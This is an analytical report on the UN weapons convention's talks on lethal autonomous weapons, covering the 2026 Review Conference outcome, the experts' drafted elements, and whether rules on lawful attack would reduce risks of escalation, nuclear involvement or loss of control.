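# Whether a CCW instrument on autonomous weapons would address strategic risk

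## The weapons convention, autonomous weapons and three kinds of strategic risk

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty through which states ban or restrict particular weapons, either because they cause more suffering than any military purpose requires or because they strike civilians and soldiers alike. Since 2014 its members have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The UN Secretary-General wanted binding rules on LAWS by the end of 2026, but the treaty's Seventh Review Conference closed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the members gave a group of government experts two more years to develop one, with its legal form still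 undecided.

The members have a set of elements, mainly rules on lawful attack, that the experts adopted by consensus in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes late cuts that Russia, the United States and others insisted on. The final version covers only international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in armed conflict, whereas earlier drafts covered international law as a whole.

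Strategic risk here means the risk of unwanted escalation between states, of nuclear use, or of losing control of weapons with consequences on that scale. A CCW instrument that follows these elements would address it only marginally. The instrument would govern what an autonomous weapon may lawfully hit. It would affect the outbreak or spread of a war only where a limit written to spare civilians also keeps the weapon under tighter control, and how much that would help is open to serious dispute.

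### How the convention works

The CCW itself is a framework of general provisions (who can join, where the rules apply, how to amend them). The weapon bans are in separate protocols, each on one class of weapon. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war.

States can choose which of the convention's protocols to join. Article 4 of the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), requires a joining state to accept at least two protocols and lets it decline the rest. A government can therefore allow a protocol on autonomous weapons to be adopted and never join it. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it. In a war between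 a state that had joined the protocol and one that had not, the rules would bind neither toward the other unless the non-member chose to accept and apply them.

Adopting a protocol requires consensus. Under Article 8, any party can propose one on "other categories of conventional weapons", and a majority of the parties, no fewer than eighteen, can have a conference convened to consider it. The conference "may agree" on a protocol, but by settled practice the parties agree only if nobody objects, so a single state can block it. The same practice applies to procedure. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), an account by the main campaign coalition for a treaty, reports that the parties' November 2023 meeting lost more than a day because Russia blocked confirmation of the rules of procedure. The delegates ended up working informally, and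 observers and civil society were shut out of the few substantive discussions.

There is a case for accepting the CCW's slow consensus process. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to UN delegates, the expert group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, noted that the CCW's 128 parties include all the major military powers. He preferred a slow consensus that included everybody to a quick fix that the militarily significant states would ignore. This argument is stronger for strategic risk than for the protection of civilians. A treaty among smaller states could still save lives in the wars those states fight, but it would do little about a crisis between two nuclear powers that had not joined.

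Under Article 1, the convention's rules at first applied only to international armed conflict. The parties extended them to civil wars in December 2001, a decision that Maresca (2002), in *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, puts "first and foremost" among the conference's results. The rules still do not cover riots or sporadic violence, and those on the use of weapons do not apply in peacetime. This matters for strategic risk because much of what makes a crisis dangerous happens before anyone has fired, such as when a drone shadows a destroyer or an air-defence radar locks on to a patrol aircraft. Rules on attack arguably begin to apply with the first shot, so they do not cover the manoeuvring that leads up to it.

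Paragraph 7 of the same article lets any protocol adopted after 1 January 2002 set its own scope. The limit to armed conflict is therefore a default, and states could write a wider rule if they all agreed. The limit to "conventional" weapons is harder to avoid, because a protocol on nuclear weapons themselves would fall outside Article 8. The article would still cover a protocol on conventional autonomous weapons used near or against nuclear forces.

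The CCW's preamble sets out broader aims than its articles. In it, the parties recall the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force and state a wish to contribute to détente and the end of the arms race. These lines count against the view that strategic risk is foreign to the CCW. But a preamble creates no duties, and the convention's five protocols all concern what weapons do to human bodies and civilian life.

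### A loitering missile and the law that already covers it

*Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement that applies the US military's definitions, describes two ways of firing an anti-tank missile with a sensor and software that recognise tanks. If an operator identifies a particular tank and launches the missile at it, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous. If the operator picks no tank and sends the missile to loiter over an area, where it finds and attacks one by itself, the same missile is an autonomous weapon.

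A person still decides to launch an autonomous weapon and chooses the area and type of target. But the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, as A News explains in a companion piece. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence, because a fairly crude sensor can be enough to trigger a strike. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote pilot makes each decision.

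The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, characterizes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The draft also covers systems whose target parameters a human set beforehand, so it includes the loitering missile.

IHL applies to that missile as it does to a rifle. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precaution requires those who plan or carry out an attack to take every practicable step to spare civilians, such as warning them or using a different weapon. The CCW's amended protocol on mines already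 sets out all three duties for that class of weapon.

Autonomous weapons make these rules difficult to satisfy because somebody has to do so at launch, before anyone can see the surroundings of the strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes.

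### From informal meetings to a missed deadline

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running record of the process, dates the talks to a 2013 decision that led to informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them, which first met in 2017. Its 2018 report listed the options that governments remain divided over: a binding instrument, a political declaration, further study of how existing law applies, or no new measures because IHL is enough. The parties endorsed a set of guiding principles in 2019. The group then failed to agree on a substantive report for its 2020 session or on conclusions in 2021, and its brief 2022 report mostly restated that states answer for their wrongful acts and must comply with IHL.

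The group received its next mandate in November 2023. It was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as reproduced in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of a later meeting. This wording gave supporters of a treaty text they could build on, and assured opponents that they had not agreed to a treaty. A less noticed part of the mandate placed the work within "the objectives and purpose of the Convention", and the experts were to take the existing protocols as an example. These instructions made the group likely to write about lawful attack. In den Bosch himself called the mandate narrowly defined, and said that other forums discuss subjects that the GGE treats lightly or not at all.

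The 2026 deadline came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who called in 2023 for a legally binding instrument by 2026. In October of that year he and the president of the ICRC made the call jointly. Within weeks the CCW parties adopted a mandate that ran to 2026 but did not include any negotiations. Stop Killer Robots suspected that the long mandate was meant to keep the issue away from the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and where 164 states had just backed a first resolution on autonomous weapons. That is a campaigner's guess about intentions, but it is clear from the documents that the mandate fell short of the appeal. In den Bosch told delegates that a binding instrument went beyond what he had been asked to deliver.

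So the date was a demand that the CCW's members had never accepted. Guterres and the ICRC president renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026. In the passage that the ICRC quotes, they ask for limits before the weapons have "proliferated beyond control". By that August, the most they could hope for from the November conference was a decision to start negotiating.

### Escalation, nuclear systems and loss of control

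Worries about these weapons have always extended beyond humanitarian harm. In the preamble to resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly mentions a lower threshold for conflict, the escalation of conflicts, and the spread of the weapons to non-state actors. Strategic risk, as defined above, has three parts. They overlap in practice, but it helps to separate them because a rule that reduces one may have no effect on another.

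Escalation is the broadest of the three kinds of strategic risk. Its most worrying form is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict starts or widens without any leader intending it. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whose airspace it had been in, and President Trump said afterwards that he had approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off at the last moment. People made these decisions, and neither side used an autonomous weapon in the sense discussed here. If an air-defence system had fired by itself and an automated response had followed, people would have had less time to change their minds.

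Nuclear systems can be involved in two ways. First, states may automate parts of nuclear command and control itself, which comprises the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders order or withhold a launch. The UN General Assembly has a separate draft resolution on artificial intelligence in those systems. Second, conventional weapons may hit something on which a nuclear force depends. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a radar station near Armavir that is part of Russia's early-warning system for ballistic missiles. No nuclear crisis followed, but a state that loses such a radar is less able to tell whether a missile attack is coming, and its commanders may wonder whether the attacker intended that.

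Loss of control means that a weapon acts outside the limits its users set, or that they cannot stop it, whatever the cause. In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* was exercising with the US Navy in the Pacific. Its Phalanx gun, which tracks and fires automatically once the crew has switched it on, was supposed to shoot at a target towed by an American A-6 aircraft, but it shot down the aircraft instead. Both airmen ejected safely, and because the two countries are allies, the matter ended with an inquiry. The same error against a rival's patrol plane could have caused a crisis. The accident also happened in peacetime, when the CCW's rules on use would not have applied by default.

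### How a lawful strike can widen a war

If the drone that hit the radar at Armavir had been autonomous rather than aimed by people, the strike could have complied with international humanitarian law. A military radar is a military objective, so the strike would have respected distinction. If the drone had also harmed no civilians and stayed within the area and hours its operators had set, there would have been no civilian harm to weigh, and the precautions would have worked. A nuclear power would still have lost part of its warning system to a strike that no one had specifically ordered.

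The CCW's protocol on mines defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a "definite military advantage". Proportionality requires weighing that advantage against harm to civilians. This comparison leaves out how the adversary's leaders will interpret the strike and how likely they are to escalate in response. A commander may consider both, and good commanders do, but as matters of strategy and politics. A machine that follows only the targeting rules would not consider either.

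The law also separates how a state may fight from whether it may use force at all, which the UN Charter governs. An aggressor and a defender have the same duties in each attack, so a weapon could start a war by sinking a warship without breaking any rule on targeting.

A stricter humanitarian rule would not necessarily reduce strategic risk. The ICRC wants any instrument to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", giving missiles, tanks, military radars and warships as examples. This makes sense for protecting civilians, because such targets are very unlikely to be civilian objects. But in a crisis between two nuclear powers, missiles, radars and warships are among the worst things an autonomous weapon could hit without orders.

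The two aims overlap in places. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS asked states to limit how long and over what area a weapon operates, to prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters, and to ensure that it can be deactivated in time. These measures were meant to protect civilians, but an officer who can deactivate a weapon for that reason can also do so because a ceasefire is about to begin. A mass killing of civilians by a faulty weapon can also bring other states into a war, so better compliance with IHL would remove some causes of escalation.

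## What the 2026 Review Conference decided

In November 2026, the CCW parties instructed the GGE to spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument on autonomous weapons, by consensus, and to recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take. They did not make any of the limits described above law. A large group of states had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol in one year. They did not secure a commitment to a binding protocol, but the two-year timetable was closer to their proposal than to the five years the United States had proposed. The dispute was mostly about the legal force of rules on lawful attack, so even if the treaty's supporters had got everything they wanted, the result would probably not have addressed escalation or nuclear systems.

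### How a majority formed

In September 2025, 42 states told the GGE that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, the chair's successive drafts. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 parties and three observer states. Several, including France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and Pakistan, have large arms industries or armies. By November the states had set out their position in a working paper, which the United Nations (2025) published with 44 names. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa no longer appeared.

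Support rose sharply in a single week of March 2026, during the GGE's second-to-last session. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, a newsletter of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, counted just over 40 supporters at the start of the week and over 70 at the end, after a group of African states joined. The chair, In den Bosch, was telling Reuters at the time that progress was urgent (Le Poidevin, 2026). Varella also reported that Belgium warned against a "consensus spree", in which delegates would keep deleting paragraphs until no one objected to the text.

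By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties. Those 70 are a majority of the convention's 128 parties, which is enough to convene a conference on a protocol but not to secure agreement there.

### The experts' report and the warnings of September

The GGE's last session, scheduled for 31 August to 4 September, ran into the early hours of 5 September. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Before the text was public, AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to it.

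A Preparatory Committee met the following week to organise the Review Conference, and in den Bosch presented the report. His speech is in a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said that the group had held thirty days of formal meetings in three years and that the result was no delegation's preferred outcome. The report recommended that the parties at the Review Conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group would continue. The experts did not recommend negotiating a treaty, and could hardly have done so by consensus.

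Austria's delegate complained that a few states had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but he still wanted the agreed elements to serve as the basis for a negotiating mandate and a protocol. He argued that another mandate merely to deliberate would not settle anything that the experts had failed to settle in their final week. This is a fair point, because after ten years of talks the remaining disagreements were political, and more discussion among experts was unlikely to persuade a government that did not want new law.

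Russia wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". It called the CCW the best platform for the subject and said that taking it elsewhere would be counterproductive. Britain hoped for a mandate that preserved the September consensus, and China for one acceptable to all. Neither asked the committee for negotiations on a treaty, which Austria was seeking and Russia had ruled out.

Russia had already raised a second problem at the committee's opening, according to another United Nations transcript. Its delegate objected to how the parties applied chapter 10 of the rules of procedure, which covers the participation of observers. Russia reads that chapter as giving non-governmental bodies no automatic right to speak in plenary. It accepted the rules for this one preparatory meeting because the meeting was technical, and on condition that observers made no accusations against states. If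 they did, Russia would treat the decision on the rules as void. It said the arrangement set no precedent and urged the parties to find a lasting solution before November.

They had been looking for one since 2023. By November 2025 the dispute had made the parties' annual meeting so fragile that its Ugandan president accepted the post on the understanding that the meeting would be short. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the same women's league, and delegates skipped the general debate. The Non-Aligned Movement, whose turn it was to nominate a president for the Review Conference, put nobody forward, and the Western group nominated the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni only in June 2026.

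### A week of informal talks

Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. They wanted a rulebook to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. They also wanted a treaty agreed within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of *The Guardian*'s coverage. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also backed a one-year mandate, for a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

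The United States answered with a much longer timetable. It proposed a five-year window to discuss optional guidelines, NPR reported in *Killer robots* (Alabama Public Radio, 2026). Other accounts differ on what the five years were for. *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a piece from the last afternoon by the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that Washington proposed that any negotiations take five years, while Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch spoke of five years to agree on a mandate. In each account, the process would have run until about the next Review Conference, since the parties hold one every five years. Docherty replied that states can conclude a treaty in 15 months. France tried to build support for a hybrid of binding and voluntary provisions.

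The formal conference stalled on the first day. NPR describes a Russian objection to the agenda. A Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), describes objections to the rules of procedure that forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Head Topics adds that the complaint was about observers, including the European Union. These accounts most likely describe the same dispute, which Russia had reserved the right to reopen in September. The members carried on informally, and observers missed many of the discussions. The exclusion also covered several states outside the convention. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president about the exclusion, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which cites *The Guardian*.

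On Thursday, Russian delegates repeatedly asked for changes to the draft final report, including to passages that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons. The conference was due to end on Friday evening, but negotiators argued over a few words through the night and emerged with a compromise between four and five on Saturday morning.

Diplomats at the conference told *The Guardian* that Russia had deliberately stalled in bad faith, while the American delegates had sought a statement everyone could accept. The diplomats spoke anonymously and most presumably wanted a stronger result, but the cancelled meetings and Thursday's amendments fit their account. Reuters also lists the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules, and *The Guardian* adds that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany prefer a voluntary agreement, so Russia may not have been the only obstacle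 to a treaty negotiation. Even if Russia had not attended, a binding mandate would have needed Washington's agreement, which it had shown no sign of giving.

It is odd that France and Germany are on that list, since both had joined the call for negotiations in 2025. They may have been willing to negotiate an instrument without insisting that it be binding. If so, the totals in the press mix different kinds of support. Reuters put the number of countries behind binding rules at around 100, *The Guardian* at over 100, and Stop Killer Robots at more than 95, while the 76 that Human Rights Watch counted in September were states ready to start negotiations. Support did grow from 42, but it is not safe to assume that 100 governments were committed to the same treaty.

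### Elaborating an instrument

According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Thöni told the Swiss broadcaster RTS that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", so the parties chose another verb, which in English is "elaborate". ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) blurs this distinction by reporting that 128 countries had agreed to open formal negotiations.

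A mandate to negotiate a protocol sets the type of document at the start. Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* reproduces an example from the 2006 Review Conference, where six states asked for a binding instrument on the humanitarian harm from cluster munitions. Four of them (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) were also among the seven states of 2026. The CCW parties did not agree to the 2006 request, and supporters of a ban concluded their treaty outside the CCW in 2008.

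The GGE's mandate to elaborate an instrument does not specify whether that means a protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. The GGE will write the text first, and in 2028 it has to recommend what form the text should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Both that recommendation and the parties' decision to act on it require consensus, so a state that opposes a treaty can take part in all the drafting and still block a binding protocol at the end.

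Delegates may still spend their days arguing over the same clauses. Uncertainty about whether the text will be binding might help in places, because a government may accept a stricter sentence if the text could turn out to be voluntary. But a government that fears it will be binding has a reason to weaken every sentence in advance. Treaty supporters have to decide how much to concede without knowing whether they will get a treaty in return.

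The Review Conference had already used the verb "elaborate" in December 2021, when it told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The group's next report, in 2022, was thin. The parties asked for elements of an instrument in 2023 and for an instrument in 2026. The best argument for counting the outcome as progress is that the assignment has become more concrete each time. This took five years, and the parties still have not said whether they want the instrument to be legally binding.

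It is less certain whether the conference endorsed the September elements. The GGE had recommended that it do so, and Russia had told the Preparatory Committee that it hoped the conference would endorse the final document. Neither Reuters nor the Associated Press mentions an endorsement in its account of the final night. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes a mandate to continue developing an instrument, which suggests that the experts will start from the elements they already have. Formal endorsement would have made it a little more awkward for a government to reopen a paragraph, but would not have prevented it, because the experts had included their reservation about future discussions in the recommendation.

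According to A News, the instrument in the new mandate is to deal with how states apply and implement humanitarian law for autonomous weapons, and the experts may also work on "other possible measures". If anything, this is narrower than the 2023 mandate, since the summary of that mandate by in den Bosch named no branch of law as its subject. Thöni also described the work to RTS in terms of humanitarian law, saying he expected it to clarify which weapons that law can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

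Strategic risk could be addressed only under the phrase "other possible measures", which is broad enough to cover notification of deployments near a rival's forces, or an agreement to keep autonomous weapons away from early-warning radars. But the 2023 mandate also included the phrase, and the experts produced no measures of that kind. In den Bosch's summary of their results covers the definition of the weapons, human control, risk mitigation and accountability, all with the aim of lawful use. A state that wants measures on strategic risk will have to persuade 127 others that the subject belongs in the CCW.

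The seven states' proposal might not have changed this. Austria justified its call by citing the weapons' "fundamental impact on peace and security", but it wanted to negotiate from the September text, which the experts had confined to humanitarian law. Making that text binding would have made its limits harder to ignore, but the negotiators would have had to add further limits to cover a crisis between nuclear powers.

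The United States told the conference that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met that week, according to *The Guardian*. Such a conversation may matter as much to the risk of war between the two countries as anything the delegates in Geneva could have adopted, though it committed neither government to anything the conference could build on.

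### Achievement or missed opportunity

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen as falling short of what Guterres had asked for. She argued that a binding instrument was still possible and urged countries to start work the following Monday. At the closing press conference, which A News covered, she also regretted that the procedural dispute had stopped the parties from reviewing their implementation of the existing convention, which is the purpose of a review conference.

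Thöni said after the night's talks that the agreement showed diplomacy could still deliver results in a divided world. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The diplomat's assessment seems about right, given the American proposal and Russia's conduct.

The campaign Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay put civilians and humanity at risk. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) quotes Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, via AFP, as saying that the mandate fell short of the urgent action needed for new rules while the technology was "racing ahead". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, also complained about the pace, saying that "diplomats are very slow".

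Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, told NPR that criminals and other non-state groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. This bears on strategic risk because an attack by such a group could set two states against each other before either knew who had launched it. A CCW protocol could affect such groups' access to these weapons only indirectly, through its members' controls on production and sales.

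The ICRC regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. In a statement quoted by ABC Color, it said the matter was urgent partly because AI systems were proving able to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and a ban on those that target people. The ban on unpredictable weapons would deal with loss of control more directly than any rule on choosing targets. In September, however, the experts had removed the references to predictability from their text.

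## What the agreed elements prohibit and require

The elements that the GGE adopted in September 2026 prohibit autonomous weapons only where existing law already forbids their use. For all other autonomous weapons, the provisions on human judgement, legal reviews, testing and accountability mostly restate duties that states already have. The paragraph that would have added the most, on making and transferring unlawful weapons, was removed less than two days before the group finished. The text is not binding, so the test for each provision is whether it would add a duty if the parties turned it into a protocol.

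UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the adopted report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The elements can be reconstructed from the December 2025 draft, the chair's explanations of his later changes, and delegates' statements in the final week. The reconstruction is fairly reliable on substance but less reliable on exact wording, partly because the UN's transcripts of the meetings are machine-generated.

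In den Bosch proposed the rolling text during the group's second session of 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions dated 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025. A new draft followed the December one on 5 June 2026, and in den Bosch put it into a draft report in July. He circulated further suggestions in August and a revised report on 3 September.

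The measures for exercising control moved from paragraph 38 on the Tuesday of the last week to 37 on the Thursday and 36 on the Friday. The elements ended at paragraph 47 when in den Bosch went through them on Thursday, but by Friday evening the recommendations that follow them were at paragraph 46. At least two paragraphs must have been dropped or merged, which fits Austria's complaint about late deletions.

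### Which weapons count

The December draft's characterization of LAWS also covers weapons that can be used without killing anyone. By the last week of talks, the characterization was in paragraph 25 and excluded systems when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets".

Delegates spent much of the first two days debating single words. Israel wanted to describe components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage a target, while Britain, Germany, Norway and others wanted components that "can" do so, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the Tuesday morning meeting. Under Israel's wording, a government could dispute what a weapon is for, arguing for example that its naval gun is meant to help a crew aim and that the automatic mode is secondary.

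In den Bosch ruled out that argument on Friday. He explained, in a statement for the record that the United Nations transcribed, that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them in the paragraph. Neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. He added that the group had considered proposals framed in those terms but had not adopted them. On this reading, the Phalanx gun that shot down the American aircraft in 1996 would count as a LAWS when it fires automatically, but the exclusion would apply if the crew picked each target themselves.

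Delegations similarly disagreed about lethality. Israel and Greece supported adding "with lethal force" to the opening sentence. Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber and less-than-lethal weapons, and Denmark noted that the law on means and methods of warfare has no lethality test. Several delegations could accept a Swiss compromise, "with force". In den Bosch's statement refers to "the manner of engagement", which suggests that a phrase of this kind remained. He also recorded that the opening sentence and the sub-paragraph on effects form a single package, so a weapon that only damages equipment is still covered.

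The exclusion for a "specific group of targets" has larger consequences. Without it, the characterization might cover an ordinary guided missile that steers itself to a target somebody chose. But if read loosely, the exclusion could exempt a weapon told to attack "enemy tanks". In den Bosch said in the opening meeting that he had avoided the phrase "group of specific targets" because it would treat each member of the group as an individual target. Norway's delegate said that "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is a specific group, even if nobody has singled out each tank. By the delegate's account, three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, and neither is everyone who shares the trait of being an enemy combatant.

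In den Bosch's Friday statement is close to Norway's view. He described a specific group as one the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category or class within which the system decides what to strike is not a specific group, so a weapon that selects targets within that class remains a LAWS. He did not repeat Norway's condition that the members be together in space and time.

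Some delegations also wanted the exclusion to depend on the timing or circumstances of the attack. Norway argued that picking a target should not be enough if the operator had no idea of the conditions in which the weapon would strike it. China replied that passively activated weapons have existed since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know when they will engage. If the exclusion required that knowledge, the characterization would include many weapons that nobody considers autonomous. Singapore suggested that operators take the anticipated circumstances into account, since they cannot determine the actual ones. In den Bosch's closing explanation defines the exclusion by who chose the group and mentions no timing condition.

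Paragraph 25 creates no duty, but it determines which attacks the other paragraphs cover. If a commander identifies a column of mobile missile launchers and sends a swarm of drones to destroy it, the drones would fall outside the elements on the chair's reading, even if they select among themselves which vehicle to hit and when. The sensitivity of the target would not change this, and general humanitarian law would apply to the strike as it does to any other. The characterization is provisional, because the December draft allowed for later changes and for excluding further types of system. Türkiye noted on Friday that paragraph 25 still carried that reservation.

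### Bans on weapons that were already unlawful

The GGE on LAWS's December draft next restates existing law in general terms. IHL applies to all weapons, past, present and future, and places its obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Where no treaty covers a case, custom, the principles of humanity and the public conscience still protect civilians and combatants, a rule already in the convention's preamble. In den Bosch removed a phrase about the law applying regardless of technology, because some rules concern one kind of weapon and make no sense for another.

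The December draft bans the use of LAWS that by nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that otherwise cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It also bans attacks with LAWS on civilians or civilian objects. All these prohibitions also apply to rifles and bombs, and the ban on weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL is circular, because any use of them is already unlawful.

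A further, more specific prohibition bars states from using LAWS whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". The closing words tie it to existing law, so a lawyer could fairly call it a restatement. It is still useful because it turns the difficulty with autonomous weapons into a test that a commander can apply before launch. If nobody can tell what the weapon will do in a particular valley over the next six hours, the commander should not launch it there.

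Supporters of a treaty say the text takes a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons outright and regulating the others. Brazil made this point on behalf of 39 parties on the opening day, according to the United Nations transcript. But the first tier does not name any type of weapon. Sri Lanka and the Holy See wanted an unconditional ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the Holy See also wanted to ban weapons whose use can be expected to kill civilians incidentally. Neither proposal is in the agreed text. ICRC (2026), a summary of the organisation's own proposals, lists a ban on targeting people among the provisions that any binding instrument would still need.

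The most important deletion, on 3 September, removed the December draft's requirement that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. States could keep or acquire a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy them afterwards. The requirement was the clearest new duty in the text, because the general law of armed conflict mostly governs how states use weapons, and bans on possession or transfer usually come from treaties about a particular weapon. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, for instance, forbids its members to transfer them.

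In den Bosch said he had deleted the paragraph because neither "shall" nor "should" worked, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of Thursday's meeting. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it belongs in a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that some states already had. He suggested that the subject could return in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that transferred weapons end up in other hands. Without the paragraph, the elements have almost no bearing on the spread of these weapons, although the General Assembly named proliferation as one of the dangers.

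### Control and human judgement

For most delegations, the paragraphs on the human role were the most important part of the text. They used to refer to "human judgement and control", which the final week's drafts deliberately changed to "control and human judgement". In the United Nations transcript of Tuesday afternoon, Israel argued that the old order suggested continuous human control over a weapon while it operates. Britain added that control comes from software limits and procedures as well as people. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

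Ireland proposed that people retain the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected, citing air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and a human could not usefully intervene. The objection is reasonable for air defence, but a drone that loiters for six hours leaves time for someone to change their mind, and a rule could have treated the two cases differently.

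The ICRC wants much stricter rules overall, but it agreed with Israel and Britain on the main point. Its delegate told the group that IHL requires people to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the machine. The ICRC believes this follows from existing law, so in its view even the text's central requirement adds no new duty.

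Russia accepts that human control matters but, according to the United Nations transcript, told the Preparatory Committee that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. The elements give states wide discretion to do so.

Delegates also disagreed about which law human judgement is meant to uphold. Bangladesh wanted a reference to international law as a whole, including the law governing the use of force, which is the branch most closely related to the outbreak of war. Israel objected that such a broad reference would bring in obligations from other legal regimes. In den Bosch settled on wording from the convention's preamble, and afterwards described the requirement as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human Rights Watch says it requires compliance with IHL alone. The two accounts are probably compatible, since lawyers often use the longer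 phrase to mean IHL, but Panama maintained that other branches apply in war too.

The practical limits come in a list of measures, and they changed a good deal between drafts.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration and area | States should limit both | Apparently kept, as limits that users "can" set |
| Number of engagements | States should limit it | Missing by 1 September, with no sign of a return |
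| Changes to the mission | The system cannot "significantly" modify its parameters without a human | Kept, with "material" as the threshold |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Probably kept, as something users can do |
| Type of target | Use restricted to "military objects" | Missing by 1 September, with no sign of a return |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if the weapon cannot comply with IHL | Deleted on 3 September |
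| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References deleted before adoption |

The word "can" weakens the limits on duration and area. As the ICRC's delegate explained, users must be able to set a limit but don't have to set one. The draft also contained no maximum area or time. Bangladesh worried that such phrasing would make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC considered the measures a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, but Canada did not believe they were existing or cumulative obligations. The December draft supports Canada's reading because it introduces the list with "should". The measures would therefore add detailed guidance, but a protocol would need firmer verbs to make them obligatory.

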